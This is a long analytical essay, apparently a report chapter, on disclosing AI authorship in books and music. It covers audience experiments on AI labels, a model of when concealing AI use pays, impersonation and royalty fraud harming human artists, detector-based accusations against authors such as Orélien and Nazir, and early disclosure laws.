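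The timing of a confession is the best evidence that the author was committed to making it. The physicist Alan Sokal, who in 1996 got a deliberately absurd article into the cultural studies journal Social Text, announced the hoax himself almost as soon as the article appeared. He had deceived the editors, whom he meant to test, for over a year, but readers for a few weeks at most. Colamedici's account came out through a journalist's investigation, when readers had already been buying the book. He may well have intended to tell them, but they have only his word for it, and anyone who has been caught can say the same. The Velvet Sundown's revised biography also described the band as an artistic provocation, after a month in which it had gained several hundred thousand listeners. An author who plans to confess can leave a dated statement with a lawyer or an editor before the first copy is sold.

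## How audiences react to an AI label and to a late discovery

Readers who turn against a novel on learning that AI wrote it may just hate AI, as the romance novelist Coral Hart implied, or they may hate having been misled. The human premium is how much more highly people rate a work, or how much more they pay for it, when they believe a human made it. Discovery, the moment when an audience learns that the creator is not who or what it was led to believe, can cause a separate loss of trust. A disappointed reader may feel both effects, but experiments can separate them. To measure the human premium, researchers show people the same work under different labels. To measure the effect of misleading people, they compare two groups who both end up believing that AI made the work, one told at the start and the other only afterwards.

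### What a label costs

Readers like a poem slightly less if they think ChatGPT wrote it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by the business scholars Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. In one, people read a ChatGPT poem about impermanence, regret or memory. Half were told that ChatGPT wrote it, and the rest that the author was "a poet". Across all the experiments, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. A drop of that size would take a poem from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7. Ratings also fell when readers believed that AI had only helped a human author. The drop seems to occur because readers find the writing less authentic.

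The human premium also exists for pictures. De Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pools 191 measurements from studies published between January 2017 and September 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*. Viewers who believed that AI had made a work liked it a little less and perceived it a little differently. The belief had a larger, though still moderate, effect on how much meaning they found in the work. Results varied widely between experiments, and the bias depended partly on the viewers' age and the style of the art, so De Rooij doubts that it is a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

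Readers' opinion of an author falls most when the author used AI to write to another person. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as an apology, an encyclopedia entry or a passage from a novel, and to rate the author. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited anywhere from none to all of the text, highlighted the sentences in question and asked for new ratings. The higher the share, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable the author seemed. Trust and affection fell most for people who wrote letters to friends. Readers were more tolerant of AI in stories and arguments, and people who knew more about AI were more tolerant in general.

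In 929 written comments, the most common theme was that the author had used AI appropriately, as an assistant. Others complained that the author had been lazy or that the text had lost its warmth. One reader wanted a few words of encouragement in the friend's own voice rather than a long letter written with AI. The penalty for using AI in creative work is usually modest, perhaps because a singer's fan or a novelist's reader expects a more personal connection than someone looking up an animal in an encyclopedia, but a less personal one than a friend in hospital.

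The amount of detail in a label also matters. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports a small experiment with 40 news readers. Their trust was about the same with a one-line notice about AI as with no notice, but a detailed notice lowered it. Around two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed notice.

### Favourites and the belief in a human maker

All these experiments tell people who made the work. Listeners on Spotify and readers on Amazon often have to guess, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied the effects of such guesses in *Beauty Is Human*. They used an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024, which showed readers 50 pictures, 24 by humans and 26 by AI image generators, and asked which were which. The organiser had left out AI pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands. The typical respondent, out of 11,123, got 60 per cent right, when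 random guessing would give 50. Respondents also named their favourite picture at the end.

Chen and colleagues analysed responses from the 9,152 people who had both named a favourite picture and judged whether a human had made it. These people called their favourite human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, whereas other respondents said so of the same pictures 54.6 per cent of the time. Some people answer "human" more readily than others, and some pictures look more human to everybody, so the researchers used a statistical model that allows for both. People were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The gap was positive for all 50 pictures. It was almost the same for favourites made by AI (21.8 points) as for those by human artists (22.4 points), and it was no smaller among people who had never seen any of the pictures before, so recognition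 of famous paintings can't fully explain it.

Even people who disliked AI art often liked AI pictures without knowing AI had made them. Among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60 per cent of those with the highest opinion. Of the critics who chose an AI picture, 80 per cent thought a human had made it. The critics scored slightly better on the whole test than any other group, so their mistakes were not due to carelessness. Across all respondents, 38 per cent chose an AI-made favourite and credited it to a human, so a later discovery would be news to them.

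In a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, participants read five poems by human poets, from Chaucer to the present day, and five that ChatGPT had written in the style of other poets. They rated each poem on 14 qualities. The researchers told one group that well-known poets had written the poems and another that an AI program had. They told a third group of 230 people nothing and asked them to guess after rating each poem. This group's guesses were less accurate than chance, and they called the AI poems human more often than the human poems. They also rated the AI poems higher for quality, at an average of 5.30 out of 7 compared with 4.18 for the human poems.

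Chen and colleagues reanalysed the guessers' responses and found the same link as with the pictures. For each extra point they gave a poem, guessers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human. They therefore seemed to associate good poems with humans, even though they rated the AI poems higher. Guessers also rated poems they took for human 0.89 points higher than poems they took for AI. As a rough comparison, telling people that a poet rather than an AI program had written the poems raised ratings by 0.81 points. Some of that effect may come from admiration for the poets, since the label named them instead of just saying "a human".

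These results show that liking a work and believing a human made it go together, but not which causes which. Someone may enjoy a picture more because she thinks a painter made it, or may decide a painter made it because it moved her. She may also sense a purpose in the picture that makes her both like it and think a person made it, or she may just want her answers to agree. The order of the questions doesn't settle this. In the picture test, people named their favourite last, so they could have picked from those they had already called human. In the poetry experiment, they gave the rating first, but they may have begun to suspect an answer as they read. Finding out would take an experiment that changes how much people enjoy a work, for example by putting them in a good mood, and then checks whether their guesses about the maker also change.

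The respondents were also readers of one blog who had chosen to take a test about AI, and nobody spent any money. Above all, the researchers had no record of how people felt after learning that AI had made their favourite picture. A critic of AI art who had loved an AI picture might have changed her mind about the picture or about AI, or been annoyed by the test.

### Learning the truth afterwards

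The clearest comparison of early and late disclosure comes from *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a public health study by Long, Oyewole and colleagues. The researchers showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about antibiotics, strep throat, skin cancer and hearing loss. Some saw a badge saying that AI had generated or edited the posts, some saw a badge saying it had not, and some saw no badge. Another group saw no badge but read afterwards that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI to make such posts and had decided not to say so.

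People who learned the truth late rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than people who had seen an AI badge from the start. Both groups believed that AI had helped make the posts, so the gap comes from the delay and the news that the agency had hidden something, not from dislike of AI. The human premium was smaller and affected the posts themselves, which lost about 0.18 points of credibility when they carried an AI badge from the start. The posts were genuine ones from the CDC's Instagram account and, as far as the researchers knew, were made without AI.

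People who saw the badge also learned less. The paper reports a 17 per cent loss of information, but this overstates the effect, because the figure seems to be a fall in the odds of a correct answer. On a quiz where people typically got 6.3 of 8 questions right, that amounts to about a quarter of one question. A health agency with millions of readers might still care about this loss, but a record label needn't worry about how much its listeners learn.

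Before the discovery, people who saw no badge did not suspect AI, and they found the posts about as credible as people who had read a denial did. From these ratings alone, a manager would conclude that silence was the best policy. I expect a denial later exposed as false would do the most damage, but the experiment did not test this.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found similar results in 13 other experiments with more than 5,000 people. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that AI had helped with the grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20 per cent less. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, did not remove the loss. Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use, and the abstract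 of the researchers' paper, *The transparency dilemma*, reports that this was true whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

These experiments tested real sources with reputations, such as an agency, a professor or a designer, and none tested an invented author. A listener who discovers that a singer doesn't exist has only the anonymous maker and the platform to distrust, and so might become warier of new artists in general, which would be worse for honest musicians. The CDC experiment also didn't include an agency that confessed late of its own accord, as some hoaxers do.

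### Laughter and betrayal

The novel *Naked Came the Stranger* became a bigger success because its author turned out to be fake. In 1966 Mike McGrady, a columnist at the New York newspaper Newsday, set out to prove that Americans would buy any book with enough sex in it. He recruited about two dozen colleagues to write a chapter or so each, and some chapters needed heavy editing because they were too good. The book came out in 1969 under the name Penelope Ashe, supposedly a demure Long Island housewife, whom McGrady's sister-in-law played in photographs and meetings with publishers. The men in the group confessed on David Frost's television show that August, after about 20,000 copies had sold. By mid-October the book had sold about 90,000 copies, and it eventually sold some 400,000.

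The Velvet Sundown's monthly listeners on Spotify also roughly tripled between late June 2025 and the time just after its makers admitted using AI. But this is little evidence of how the original fans felt, because Spotify's figure counts everyone who has played an artist in the previous 28 days. Fans who stopped listening at the admission stayed in the total for up to four weeks, while newcomers were added at once. Finding out whether the June listeners felt cheated would require checking whether they were still listening in August, which only Spotify could do.

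The sales of McGrady's novel are weak evidence for the same reason. About 70,000 people bought it in the weeks after the confession, but most of them presumably knew about the hoax and wanted a souvenir of a famous prank. Publicity can attract more buyers than a sense of betrayal drives away, so a maker can profit from a discovery even if it hurts everyone who was fooled.

Among people who were fooled, the reaction seems to depend largely on what they had given. Penelope Ashe's first readers had paid for a titillating book and got one. JT LeRoy's friends had spent hours on the telephone with a troubled young man who didn't exist. The same work can also matter more to some readers than to others. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which people read stories based on real responses from a community and were told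 at the end that AI had written them. Some participants were indifferent and others were strongly concerned. One had thought the stories were about "real people not made up stories", and another took them less seriously.

Reactions also depend on who a hoax mocks or hurts and who reveals it. McGrady was mocking the reading public as a whole, so any single reader could laugh at the others. Nobody could laugh that way about Binjamin Wilkomirski's false memoir, which hurt real survivors, among others. McGrady's group also confessed within months and faced the audience in person, instead of waiting for a journalist to expose them. Their success fits the finding that exposure by a third party does the most damage, though a few famous cases can't prove it.

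Audiences can give a creator credit for being open about using AI without thinking better of the work. In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a small study of labels on social media, one viewer appreciated that a creator "at least admitted it" and had explained the edits. Another said that AI images inspired less trust even when the publisher disclosed them unprompted. Forgiving the maker of an AI persona and still enjoying the songs are therefore separate judgements, and a maker who hopes that the audience will laugh is counting on both.

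### When hiding pays

If an AI label lowers a work's value to its maker and exposure lowers it more, the maker has to weigh one loss against the other. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this choice for a platform such as YouTube, where creators earn a share of the revenue from their work. For a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose that an unlabelled work is worth 100 to its maker. With an AI label it is worth 70, because some of the audience loses interest. If the maker hides the AI and gets caught, it is worth 35, because the audience marks it down for the AI and again for the concealment.

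A maker who discloses AI use gets 70 for certain. A maker who hides it gets 35 if caught and 100 otherwise, so if the chance of being caught is β, the average is 100 − 65β. This is more than 70 when β is below 30/65, or about 46 per cent. If the platform also fines anyone it catches 20, the average falls to 100 − 85β, and hiding gives the higher average only when β is below about 35 per cent.

If there is no fine, hiding pays when β, the chance of being caught, is less than (1 − f)/(1 − fk). Here f is the share of its value that a work keeps after an AI label (0.7 in the example), and k is the share of that remaining value that survives being caught (0.5). The size of the human premium therefore matters a great deal. If a label lowered a work's value by only 6 per cent, close to the drop in ratings that Raj and his colleagues measured, and getting caught halved what was left, hiding would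 pay only when the chance of being caught was below about 11 per cent. This calculation treats ratings as income, which they aren't, but it suggests that makers have less to gain from hiding than they may think, provided that exposure does sharply reduce a work's value.

Being caught may not hurt the maker of an AI persona much. The penalty for being caught, k, depends on the creator having a reputation to lose, and the maker of an invented singer can drop the name and start again. Hart publishes under many pen names, so readers who gave up on one might keep buying the others. If being caught does no more harm than a label would have, k is 1 and the maker does better by hiding unless discovery is certain. If a scandal brings in new customers, as it did for Penelope Ashe, being caught may even be the best outcome.

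Wu and colleagues let f vary between creators, since some audiences mind AI more than others. They also assume that the platform's detector is right more than half the time, so a creator with the numbers in the example would disclose. But for illustration they set k at 0.8 and detection at 60 per cent. With those values and no fine, hiding would be worthwhile for any AI user whose audience would keep less than about 77 per cent of its interest after seeing a label, so the creators with the most reason to hide are those whose audiences mind AI most.

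Their results give less reason to hope that platforms will enforce labels themselves. A platform gains from compulsory disclosure only when AI work is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. As AI improves, the platform's most profitable fine for hiding AI use eventually drops to zero, because labels would drive people away from content that earns it money. Compulsory disclosure always makes hidden AI work rarer and reduces creators' total earnings. It raises the average quality of work on the platform only while AI work is worse than human work.

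The model leaves out the audience's interest in the truth. It counts an undetected AI song at full value, even for a listener who wanted a human singer. The main premise of the defence of concealment is that such a listener loses nothing, and the model assumes this instead of testing it. It also assumes that human creators whom the detector wrongly flags can always clear their names at no cost. The case of Thélyson Orélien, the novelist whom the Goncourt academy dropped from its longlist, suggests that appeals do not always work that way.

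### Something people value, or a prejudice?

Defenders of labels can cite the human premium as evidence that people value the human effort and experience behind a work, which concealment takes away without their knowledge. Defenders of concealment can cite it as evidence that labels make people mark down good work because of where it came from, and that without a label they would judge it fairly.

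There is good evidence of prejudice against text labeled as AI. Long and colleagues put an AI badge on accurate posts by human professionals, and people found them less believable. Nakano and colleagues' readers left 132 comments complaining that a text was mechanical or unnatural, usually after reading that AI had written part of it. But GPT-4o had written every text in full, with light corrections by a person, and the researchers' software had chosen the highlighted sentences at random. Some readers may have noticed real faults in AI prose, but those faults can't have been confined to randomly chosen sentences. One person who believed that a GPT-4o report was entirely human work praised its author as very intelligent, capable and sincere. The poetry guessers likewise preferred ChatGPT's poems as long as nobody told them who had written them.

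Even a small prejudice can matter in a competition. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) reports that disclosing AI help lowered the average rating of essays and stories, and could sharply reduce the share of AI-assisted pieces among the top-ranked ones. A 6 per cent penalty makes little difference to a reader choosing a novel but can keep a writer from winning a prize. Labels may also affect how people work. According to Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity*, people who expected a lay audience to hear about their use of an image generator wrote prompts 32 per cent shorter and reported 14 per cent less effort. If that happens outside the laboratory, labels could make some AI work worse and so seem to justify people's low opinion of it.

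But "prejudice" describes some ratings better than others. Readers who believe a post about strep throat less because of an AI badge are making a mistake, since its accuracy doesn't depend on who wrote it, but the sincerity of an apology does depend on its author. De Rooij found the largest effect on how much meaning people see in art, where the artist's intentions plausibly matter, and smaller effects on perception and liking. In Raj's experiments, the label lowered ratings by making the work seem less authentic, and authenticity is partly a fact about a work's origin. A reader who finds a poem about regret less moving because nobody felt the regret has not misjudged the words. On this evidence, the human premium reflects more prejudice in judgements of accuracy and style, and more real preference in judgements of sincerity and meaning.

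Even if the premium is only prejudice, an invented biography doesn't protect readers from their own bias, as a screen does in orchestra auditions. It tells people that a human made the work, and so uses their bias to sell it. Players at an audition know that the screen is there, and listeners can agree to judge songs blind. The respondents to the AI art test agreed to judge blind too, and seem to have enjoyed it.

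People who discover late that a work was made with AI lose more trust than people who are told early. Prejudice against AI can't explain the difference, since both groups know about the AI, and the difference would remain even if everyone came to admire AI art. The preference for work believed to be human may well shrink. Chen and colleagues found the link between liking a picture and thinking it human weakest among people who admire AI art, and readers who knew more about AI were more forgiving in the Japanese experiment. Schilke and Reimann write in their account for the University of Arizona that it is unclear whether the penalty for disclosure will fade as AI becomes normal. If it does, makers will have less reason to hide their use of AI, and audiences who catch them hiding it will have more reason to wonder why.

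## Harm to human writers and musicians

An AI persona can harm a writer or musician who was never fooled by it. People may sell generated work under her name, or generated songs may take royalties that would otherwise have gone to her. Because so much AI use is hidden, readers may also start to suspect that a machine made her work.

### Borrowing a real name

In August 2023 a reader alerted Jane Friedman, an American writer who reports on the publishing industry, to about half a dozen new books on Amazon that were listed under her name but that she hadn't written. The books, all on writing and publishing, also appeared on her profile at Goodreads, a book review site that Amazon owns. In a blog post, *I Would Rather See My Books Get Pirated Than This* (2023), Friedman said that their opening pages read like answers she had got from ChatGPT. Amazon asked whether she had trademarked her name,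 and closed the case when she said no. It removed the books after her post spread widely. The next month it limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day.

Any money Friedman lost is hard to estimate, since people who bought the fakes might not have bought a real book of hers. The risk to her reputation is easier to see, because a reader who paid for a bad guide would have blamed her for it. An invented author doesn't harm anyone in this way. Whoever was behind Margaux Blanchard, an invented freelance journalist, had to build up her record one article at a time, whereas an impostor who takes a real person's name gets that person's record immediately.

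In 2026 an impostor placed an article in Science under the name of the journalist Caroline Williams. Searching for the name helped to expose Blanchard, but here it could have reassured an editor, because Williams is a real journalist. Readers would also hold her responsible for any mistakes in the article.

Musicians face the same problem on streaming services. On 10 September 2026 a song called "Riding High" appeared on the official Spotify page of Lathe of Heaven, a punk band from Brooklyn. Maiberg (2026) explains in *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music* that he made it by typing a simple prompt into Udio, a song generator. Without telling the band, he used a loophole in the way distributors deliver music to put the song on the band's pages at Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music. Fans would have noticed that it sounded nothing like the band, but a scammer would still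 collect royalties when they clicked to find out what it was.

The loophole is years old, and Maiberg reports that people who make cheap AI music now exploit it widely. His test shows that the trick is easy, but because it involved only one band, it can't show how many others have lost money. An AI label wouldn't have solved the band's problem. Fans who saw one on "Riding High" might have concluded that Lathe of Heaven had started using AI, which could have hurt the band more than an unexplained bad song.

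### Sharing the royalties

Most streaming services pay for music out of a shared pool. Each month the service sets aside part of its income from subscriptions and advertising, about two-thirds in Spotify's case, and divides it according to each recording's share of all plays. Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play songs 250 million times. Each play is then worth 0.4 cents, and a singer's 500,000 plays bring in $2,000, which she may have to share with a record company.

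Now suppose someone uploads AI songs and has bots play them 25 million times. Bots add little to the service's income, so the pool stays about the same size but is divided among 275 million plays. The singer's $2,000 falls to about $1,818, although she hasn't lost any listeners. If real people play the AI songs instead of human ones, the total stays at 250 million plays and only the musicians they stopped playing lose money. If the AI songs attract new subscribers, the pool grows and musicians may lose nothing.

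Songs that nobody plays take nothing from the pool, so the number of AI uploads exaggerates the harm. In April 2026 Deezer, the streaming service that had labelled The Velvet Sundown's album, reported almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, or 44 per cent of new uploads. But these tracks got only 1 to 3 per cent of plays, and Deezer judged 85 per cent of those plays to be fraudulent and refused to pay for them. Even at 3 per cent, the singer in the example would lose about $60 of her $2,000 if Deezer paid for every AI play, and about $9 if it excluded the fraudulent ones. The true loss may be larger, because Deezer can count only the songs that its AI detector recognises. But Deezer also licenses the detector to other companies, so it has a reason to stress how common AI music is.

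Fraud can cost musicians far more when a streaming service fails to catch it. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, and said he had collected more than $10 million in royalties. Bots had been inflating play counts long before AI music, but a few songs with enormous numbers of plays attract attention. AI made it cheap to produce a vast catalogue. According to the indictment, Smith avoided attention by spreading the plays thinly over so many songs, which were credited to invented artists with names like Calm Baseball.

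Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, pays authors from a similar pool, a monthly fund divided according to how many of their pages subscribers read. Someone who publishes four novels a week, as Coral Hart does, can take a share that few authors writing without AI could match. But Amazon sets the size of the fund each month and can increase it, so a human author's loss is harder to calculate than a singer's.

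Hiding the AI causes only part of this harm. Labelling every AI song would not affect Smith's alleged scheme, in which bots played the songs. It would also matter little to people who play background music without looking at the screen. If a label would put off 6 per cent of an AI song's listeners, roughly the drop in ratings that researchers have found for creative work with an AI label, then concealment accounts for only 6 of every 100 plays that the song takes from human musicians. If the label would put off 30 per cent, concealment accounts for 30. The share is probably highest for personas like Gabe Farrow, The Velvet Sundown's imaginary singer, whose listeners may become fans of someone they think is real.

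A musician who loses fans to a better singer has no grievance, and many people would say the same about losing them to an openly artificial one, unless the software's makers wronged musicians by training it on their recordings. Losing fans to an AI singer passed off as human is more like selling free-range eggs next to a farmer who puts the same label on eggs from caged hens. The honest farmer loses sales because of the lie, even though she knows where the other eggs came from.

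Forecasts of lost income usually combine losses from AI competition with losses from concealment. In December 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect creators' royalties, predicted that AI could put 24 per cent of music creators' income at risk by 2028. Its member societies have an interest in a high estimate, and its study covered AI music in general, not specifically music passed off as human work. The evidence that AI competes with human musicians is therefore much stronger than the evidence that concealment has cost them a lot of money.

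### Four accused authors

Concealment harms human authors more directly when it makes readers suspicious of all of them. In 2026, four disputes over fiction threatened a contract or a prize.

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Early reviews were good, and Hachette, one of the largest American publishers, planned to release it in the United States in May 2026. In early 2026, readers began criticizing its prose online, and a Goodreads reviewer was "quite certain" that ChatGPT had written it. *Ghostwriting or Genius?* (Cordingley, 2026) notes that some accusers relied on an AI detector called Pangram. In March, the New York Times showed Hachette its own evidence, and the publisher cancelled the American edition a day later, saying it had conducted a thorough review, according to The Washington Times (2026). *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It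 Was AI-Generated* (Newser, 2026) reports that Hachette also discontinued the British edition.

Ballard says that she wrote the book herself and that an acquaintance she hired to edit it used AI tools. A detector can't test this claim, because the score would be the same whoever had used the software. Drafts from before the editing might help. Briefly's *Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl after suspected AI use* quotes her as saying that her name is ruined "for something I didn't even personally do". In April Publishers Weekly (2026) quoted the publishing analyst Thad McIlroy, who complained that Hachette had given her no chance to defend herself. Hachette's review may have been careful, but a day is a short time to hear an author's side.

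Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer, won the Caribbean region of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize in May 2026 with "The Serpent in the Grove". Within a week Ethan Mollick, an American professor who writes about AI, posted that the story looked entirely AI-generated. Critics pointed to its "not this, but that" sentences and its 28 or so dashes in 3,385 words, and accusers cited the AI detector Pangram. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that the magazine Granta, which had published the story, put it through Claude and got the answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Granta's Sigrid Rausing said that people might never know whether AI wrote it.

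Nazir insisted that the story was his own work and that detectors mistake polished prose for AI. He told the Observer that chronic health conditions stop him from typing at a desk, so he dictates to speech-to-text software and edits very little by keyboard. Another writer, Kevin Jared Hosein, thought it damning that Nazir had admitted to using AI on his author photograph, though altering a photograph is very different from generating a story. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said in May that it had to rely on trust until there was a reliable way to detect AI. Nazir was later officially cleared, according to Cordingley, and The Australian reported that he then won the prize.

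Jerry Falade lost a $2 million publishing deal for his first novel after allegations that he had used AI to write it. He denied this and said racial bias was involved. OECD's *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations Spark Controversy*, a short summary marked as AI-generated, reports that his agent and publishers withdrew because they couldn't verify the manuscript's origins. It mentions neither a detector score nor any drafts, so readers can't judge from it whether the allegations were true. On this account, the publishers withdrew without claiming to have proved that he used AI, and most novelists would find it hard to prove that they wrote every sentence themselves.

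The best-documented dispute is about Thélyson Orélien and the Goncourt. On 21 September, @Pangramed, an anonymous X account with 92 followers, accused him of using AI. Its evidence was screenshots of Pangram results. Four days later, the academy dropped his novel, calling it "in all likelihood, largely the product of artificial intelligence".

Orélien, who dates his first draft to 2019, said he had used AI for research but not for writing. He and his publishers began assembling a record of how he wrote the book. Le Nouvelliste's *L'éditeur québécois Boréal maintient son soutien à Thélyson Orélien après son démenti* (2026) reports that on 14 October his Canadian publisher, Boréal, was still selling the book because it had no conclusive evidence of AI use. A week later, Boréal dropped him. MTL Blog's *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after saying it found evidence* (2026) reports that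 Orélien had decided to stop work on the record and that Boréal then ordered its outside analysis of the manuscript. His decision to stop counts somewhat against him, but he had also been facing racist abuse for weeks, and Boréal had earlier suspended promotion out of concern for his well-being.

The analysis found traces of AI but couldn't determine how much of the novel AI had written. The day after Boréal's announcement, RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reported that Orélien still maintained he had written the book. He has also apologised for the plagiarism in his early work, which makes his word less reliable but doesn't show how he wrote the novel.

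The accusation didn't stop people from buying the book. *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (Pereira, 2026) reported nearly 65,000 sales in six weeks, with a peak after the post on X. As with Penelope Ashe's novel, many of the new buyers were presumably curious about the controversy. The publishing industry also recovered quickly. *Tout ça pour ça!* (Morales, 2026), an opinion column from mid-November, described how juries had awarded the autumn prizes, a major book fair had closed with record sales, and publishers were already looking ahead to January.

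### When an accurate detector accuses the innocent

Pangram is among the best AI detectors. Cordingley cites studies in which it detected more than 95 per cent of AI text and wrongly flagged virtually no human writing. But the chance that an accused writer is innocent also depends on what proportion of the texts checked were written by AI.

Suppose a short-story prize receives 10,000 entries, of which AI wrote 100. The organisers use a detector that catches 95 per cent of AI stories and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. It flags 95 AI stories and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than half of the 194 accused writers are innocent. If AI wrote only 10 of the entries, the detector would catch 9 or 10 of them and accuse about 100 innocent people.

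In general, if p is the share of texts that AI wrote, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and a is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, the share of accused writers who are innocent is

a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + dp].

When AI texts are rare, most of the texts a detector flags can be human-written. As AI writing becomes common, a larger share of the texts the same detector flags will be AI-written.

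Pangram's makers say it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human-written texts. At that rate, with 100 AI stories among the 10,000 entries, about one of the 96 writers accused would be innocent. So if the company's figure is right, the rarity of AI texts is a weak reason to distrust Pangram, and a false alarm would be a poor explanation for its result on Orélien's novel. But even a very low rate can harm many people when many texts are tested. A bookseller that tested two million human-written books would wrongly flag about 200 of them.

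The more serious doubt is whether the rate applies to every kind of writing. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven early detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of these essays as AI-generated, but they almost always passed essays by American schoolchildren. Today's detectors are much better, but a low average error rate can still hide a far higher rate for some groups of writers. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1 in 100 stories by people who dictate, for example, the prize's organisers would need to treat its flags on those stories much more cautiously.

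People also usually test a book because its prose already sounds like a chatbot's. This makes it more likely that AI was involved, but the detector may be reacting to the same phrases that made the reader suspicious, so the reader's hunch and the detector's score can be closer to one piece of evidence than two. Asking Claude, as Granta did, adds even less, because a chatbot's opinion about who wrote a story doesn't come with a measured error rate.

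An author's files, drafts and ability to discuss the book are evidence that depends less on the prose. Jarrel de Matas, who teaches health humanities at the University of Texas Medical Branch, told Global Voices that when medical residents present their written case reports in person, the quality of the talk sometimes doesn't match the writing. Such checks have their own bias, since a shy author may struggle to discuss a book she wrote, and one who deletes drafts will have none to show. But they can at least provide evidence of how the text was written, which a detector can only infer from the finished text.

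### Who gets accused

Falade and Orélien both said that racism played a part in the accusations against them, and many of Orélien's defenders agree. His novel about a Haitian migrant had political enemies as well as admirers. One admirer was Robert Ménard, the mayor of Béziers, whom critics often associate with the far right. He said the book had made him rethink his view of migrants.

De Vignemont (2026), in *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box*, an article in New Lines Magazine, argues that the people behind @Pangramed had motives beyond a love of literature for attacking the book. One of them was Samuel Fitoussi, a columnist for the conservative newspaper Le Figaro and the author of *Woke Fiction*. He repeatedly denied involvement to AFP, then told Le Figaro three days later that he had worked on the account with four other people. She argues that the group stood to gain politically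 by bringing down a Black immigrant whose story about migration was close to winning the Goncourt, and that they could also draw attention to their own essays and media outlets and create a market for AI detection tools. Mouliès (2026), in *Un chemin vers l'impossible*, a review of the novel, also described a campaign with openly racist overtones.

Fitoussi denies any political motive and says he was defending the moral pact between authors and readers. His earlier denials make it reasonable to doubt him, but the motives behind the campaign tell us little about whether Orélien used AI. De Vignemont published her article the day before Boréal announced its findings, and Boréal had a strong commercial reason to find nothing, since it was about to reprint the book.

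They matter more for deciding whether other authors have received the same treatment. After the accusation, somebody ran the other 15 books on the Goncourt list through Pangram. The academy's president said they had passed easily, apart from "a few ridiculous dregs", and did not name the books in which Pangram had found these. Small amounts of AI text may well deserve less attention than a result close to 100 per cent. But if people test some authors because they dislike them, and others because of a rule, the first group will face more accusations even if everyone uses AI equally often. Four disputes can't show how common this is. Finding out would require testing a large sample of books regardless of who wrote them.

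Another explanation is that the software mistakes certain styles for AI writing. Orélien said that the repetitions and rhythms in his novel came from Haitian and Caribbean speech. The French AI specialist Benoît Raphaël tested this by running chapters from two Haitian novels, and later four, through Pangram, which classified them as human. According to Cordingley, it also classified samples of Orélien's poetry, criticism and short prose from before 2023 as human. The test is small, and Orélien's earlier samples were not from novels, but the results count against the theory that Haitian French confuses Pangram.

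The critic Lina Abushouk, writing about Nazir, offers a third explanation, which doesn't depend on his having used AI. She argues that prize judges have come to expect lush atmosphere, hard labour and endurance in prose from poor countries, and that language models can reproduce this style because they learned from many examples of it. A human writer who gives judges what they want may then sound like a machine. The hoaxes that assumed another ethnic identity, such as the Yasusada poems, also succeeded by meeting editors' expectations. If Abushouk is right, writers from these countries can win prizes for a style and then be accused of using AI because of it.

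James O'Sullivan, who studies literary style with computers, found several features of AI prose in Nazir's story but warned against calling someone a fraud on the basis of a detector's screenshot and a social media post. He expects false accusations to fall on people whose style overlaps with a chatbot's for innocent reasons. Some people already change how they write to avoid being accused. Global Voices describes a Trinidadian schoolgirl who puts mistakes into her essays on purpose, and loses marks for them, because her teachers use an AI checker that treats perfect work as AI-generated.

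## Disclosure laws from lip-synced concerts to chatbots

Readers rely on AI detectors to accuse authors partly because publishers rarely have to state how a book was made. Governments could require such a statement. American legislators first tried something similar with pop concerts.

### Notices on concert tickets

In May 1990 two New Jersey assemblymen, Neil Cohen and Joseph Mecca, introduced a bill to make promoters tell fans when a singer would mime. People called such proposals "Milli Vanilli bills", though the duo's producer did not confess until that November. According to Jezebel's *In Sync We Trust*, Cohen defended the bill by citing a Janet Jackson show in New York. "People were paying for a live performance and not getting it," he said. Jackson mimed to her own voice, so he was objecting to the use of a recording, not to the use of another person's voice. Promoters told Time that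 tapes cut costs and let fans see something "close to what they see on MTV".

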